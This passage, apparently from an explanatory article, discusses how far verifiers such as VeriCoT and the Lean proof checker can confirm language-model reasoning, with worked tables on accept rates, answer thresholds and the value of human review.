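In one example, a rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. One step in the chain is that he is at most 18. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver can then confirm both the step and the conclusion. The premise wouldn't have been enough to confirm a step putting him at 15 or younger.

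The table shows how VeriCoT performed on three tasks. The accept rates follow from the paper's other figures and count a chain as correct if its final answer is right:

| Task | Right answers overall | Chains validated | Right answers among validated chains | True-accept rate | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 11% |
| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 10% |
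| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 21% |

VeriCoT is a useful filter for answers on puzzles, where validation multiplies the odds of a right answer by five. In biomedicine it multiplies them by only 1.2. Some of the right answers it rejected may have had unsupported chains, like D, so the low true-accept rates may not be entirely due to mistakes. Still, this difference between puzzles and biomedicine is to be expected if logic helps most where the text supplies all the facts.

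Feng, Weir and colleagues acknowledge that the solver proves only that the translated steps follow from the premises. The language model may have mistranslated a step or supplied a bad premise. For candidate B, it could supply "The Empire State Building opened in 1930" as common knowledge, and every later step would still be valid. A second model can review the premises, and in the tax-law task it accepted 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. But the second model is also a language model, and it relies partly on what it learned in training.

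### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. Someone states a theorem in Lean's formal language, a model writes a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof establishes exactly that theorem from the given definitions and accepted axioms.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how well this can work. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, states roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), a model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement decades earlier, so there was a clear original to compare the formal theorem with.

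The same announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also covered a result in physics. Yang reports that Lean had verified the mathematics and computer science results, but that experts were still reviewing the physics. OpenAI described all these manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside specialists to organise groups to study them.

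Lean doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. It will certify that 1930 − 1889 = 41, which is true but doesn't make candidate B correct. Subtler mismatches occur when a formal statement leaves out a condition or assumes too much. If its assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both above and below 2, any conclusion follows, so the proof is worthless.

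This check had not kept up with the supply of proofs in October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

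A certificate may also cover only some of the claims in the text beside it. In December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it in a stricter, smooth sense. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the certificate does not cover that claim.

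The Lean proof of the counterexample also uses a different argument from the main paper's. Lean has therefore confirmed the conclusion without checking the argument that most readers will read. Similarly, confirming a model's final answer does not confirm the reasoning chain that led to it.

Comparing a formal statement with the original question is usually much less work than checking the proof, so Lean saves experts a lot of effort. But they still need to use judgement about the question itself, as Erdős problem 75 showed.

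Formal checking can also reject good ideas. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models 24 tasks that required a proof acceptable to Lean or one of two other formal tools. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 16 on average. On a related set of 40 tasks, it found the right method for eight tasks but still failed them, for reasons such as not following the checker's protocol. Such failures lower the true-accept rate but don't let false statements through.

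### Setting a threshold for answering

A system can decline to answer when even its best candidate falls below an acceptance threshold. The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

As in Stroebl and colleagues' scoring, let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost c, and declining be worth 0. If the best candidate has a probability q of being right, submitting it is worth q − c(1 − q) on average. This is positive only if

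q > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the harm is ten times the good, the threshold is 91%.

Verifier scores often aren't accurate probabilities, so a developer needs labelled questions to find out how often each range of scores is right. Suppose a test on 1,000 questions gives these results for the top-scoring candidates:

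| Score of best candidate | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Below 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 120 | 20% |

Raising the threshold then has the following effect:

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Net value if c = 3 | Net value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
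| None | 1,000 | 710 | 290 | −160 | −2,190 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 680 | 170 | 170 | −1,020 |
| 0.7 | 650 | 580 | 70 | 370 | −120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 320 | 180 |

The first increase removes 120 wrong answers and only 30 right ones. The last removes only 50 wrong answers and 200 right ones, so it is worthwhile when c is 10 but not when c is 3.

No threshold in the table removes the last 20 errors, which are the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest. Candidate B will be among them if the verifier makes the same mistake about 1930 as the generator. Searching for the date could lower B's score because, unlike raising the threshold, it adds information that neither model has.

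### When human review is worth its cost

Instead of declining, a system can pass a candidate to a person. Suppose a reviewer always judges correctly whether a candidate is right, and a review costs h, measured in the same units as a right answer. Compared with the better of submitting and declining, review gains

min(q, c(1 − q)) − h

Reviewing a candidate that the system would otherwise decline has a benefit of q, the chance of recovering a right answer. Reviewing one that it would otherwise submit has a benefit of c(1 − q), the expected harm prevented. Review is therefore most valuable for uncertain candidates and least valuable for those that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

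With c at 3 and h at 0.3, reviewing the two middle groups in the example raises the net value. The system submits the top 400 answers directly, sends 450 to a reviewer and declines the other 150. It produces 680 right answers and 20 wrong ones. After subtracting 135 for the reviews, the net value is 485, compared with 370 for the best threshold alone.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and reading a long chain takes time. Evidence from a search can reduce both problems by showing the reviewer which claim is in doubt and what the sources say about it. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues intended ReasonDiag to work this way. About 31% of its flags are correct, so a reader has to check roughly three flagged sentences to find one real error, which is still much less than reading a hundred steps. Sixteen people who tried it rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, but the study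 didn't compare their speed or accuracy with that of people reading the plain text.

The example also shows when to review even the answers that look safe. A candidate in the top group has a 5% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worth 0.15 when c is 3, half of the 0.3 needed to justify a review. Reviewing it is justified once a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as a right one does good, which could easily be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for the age of a building.
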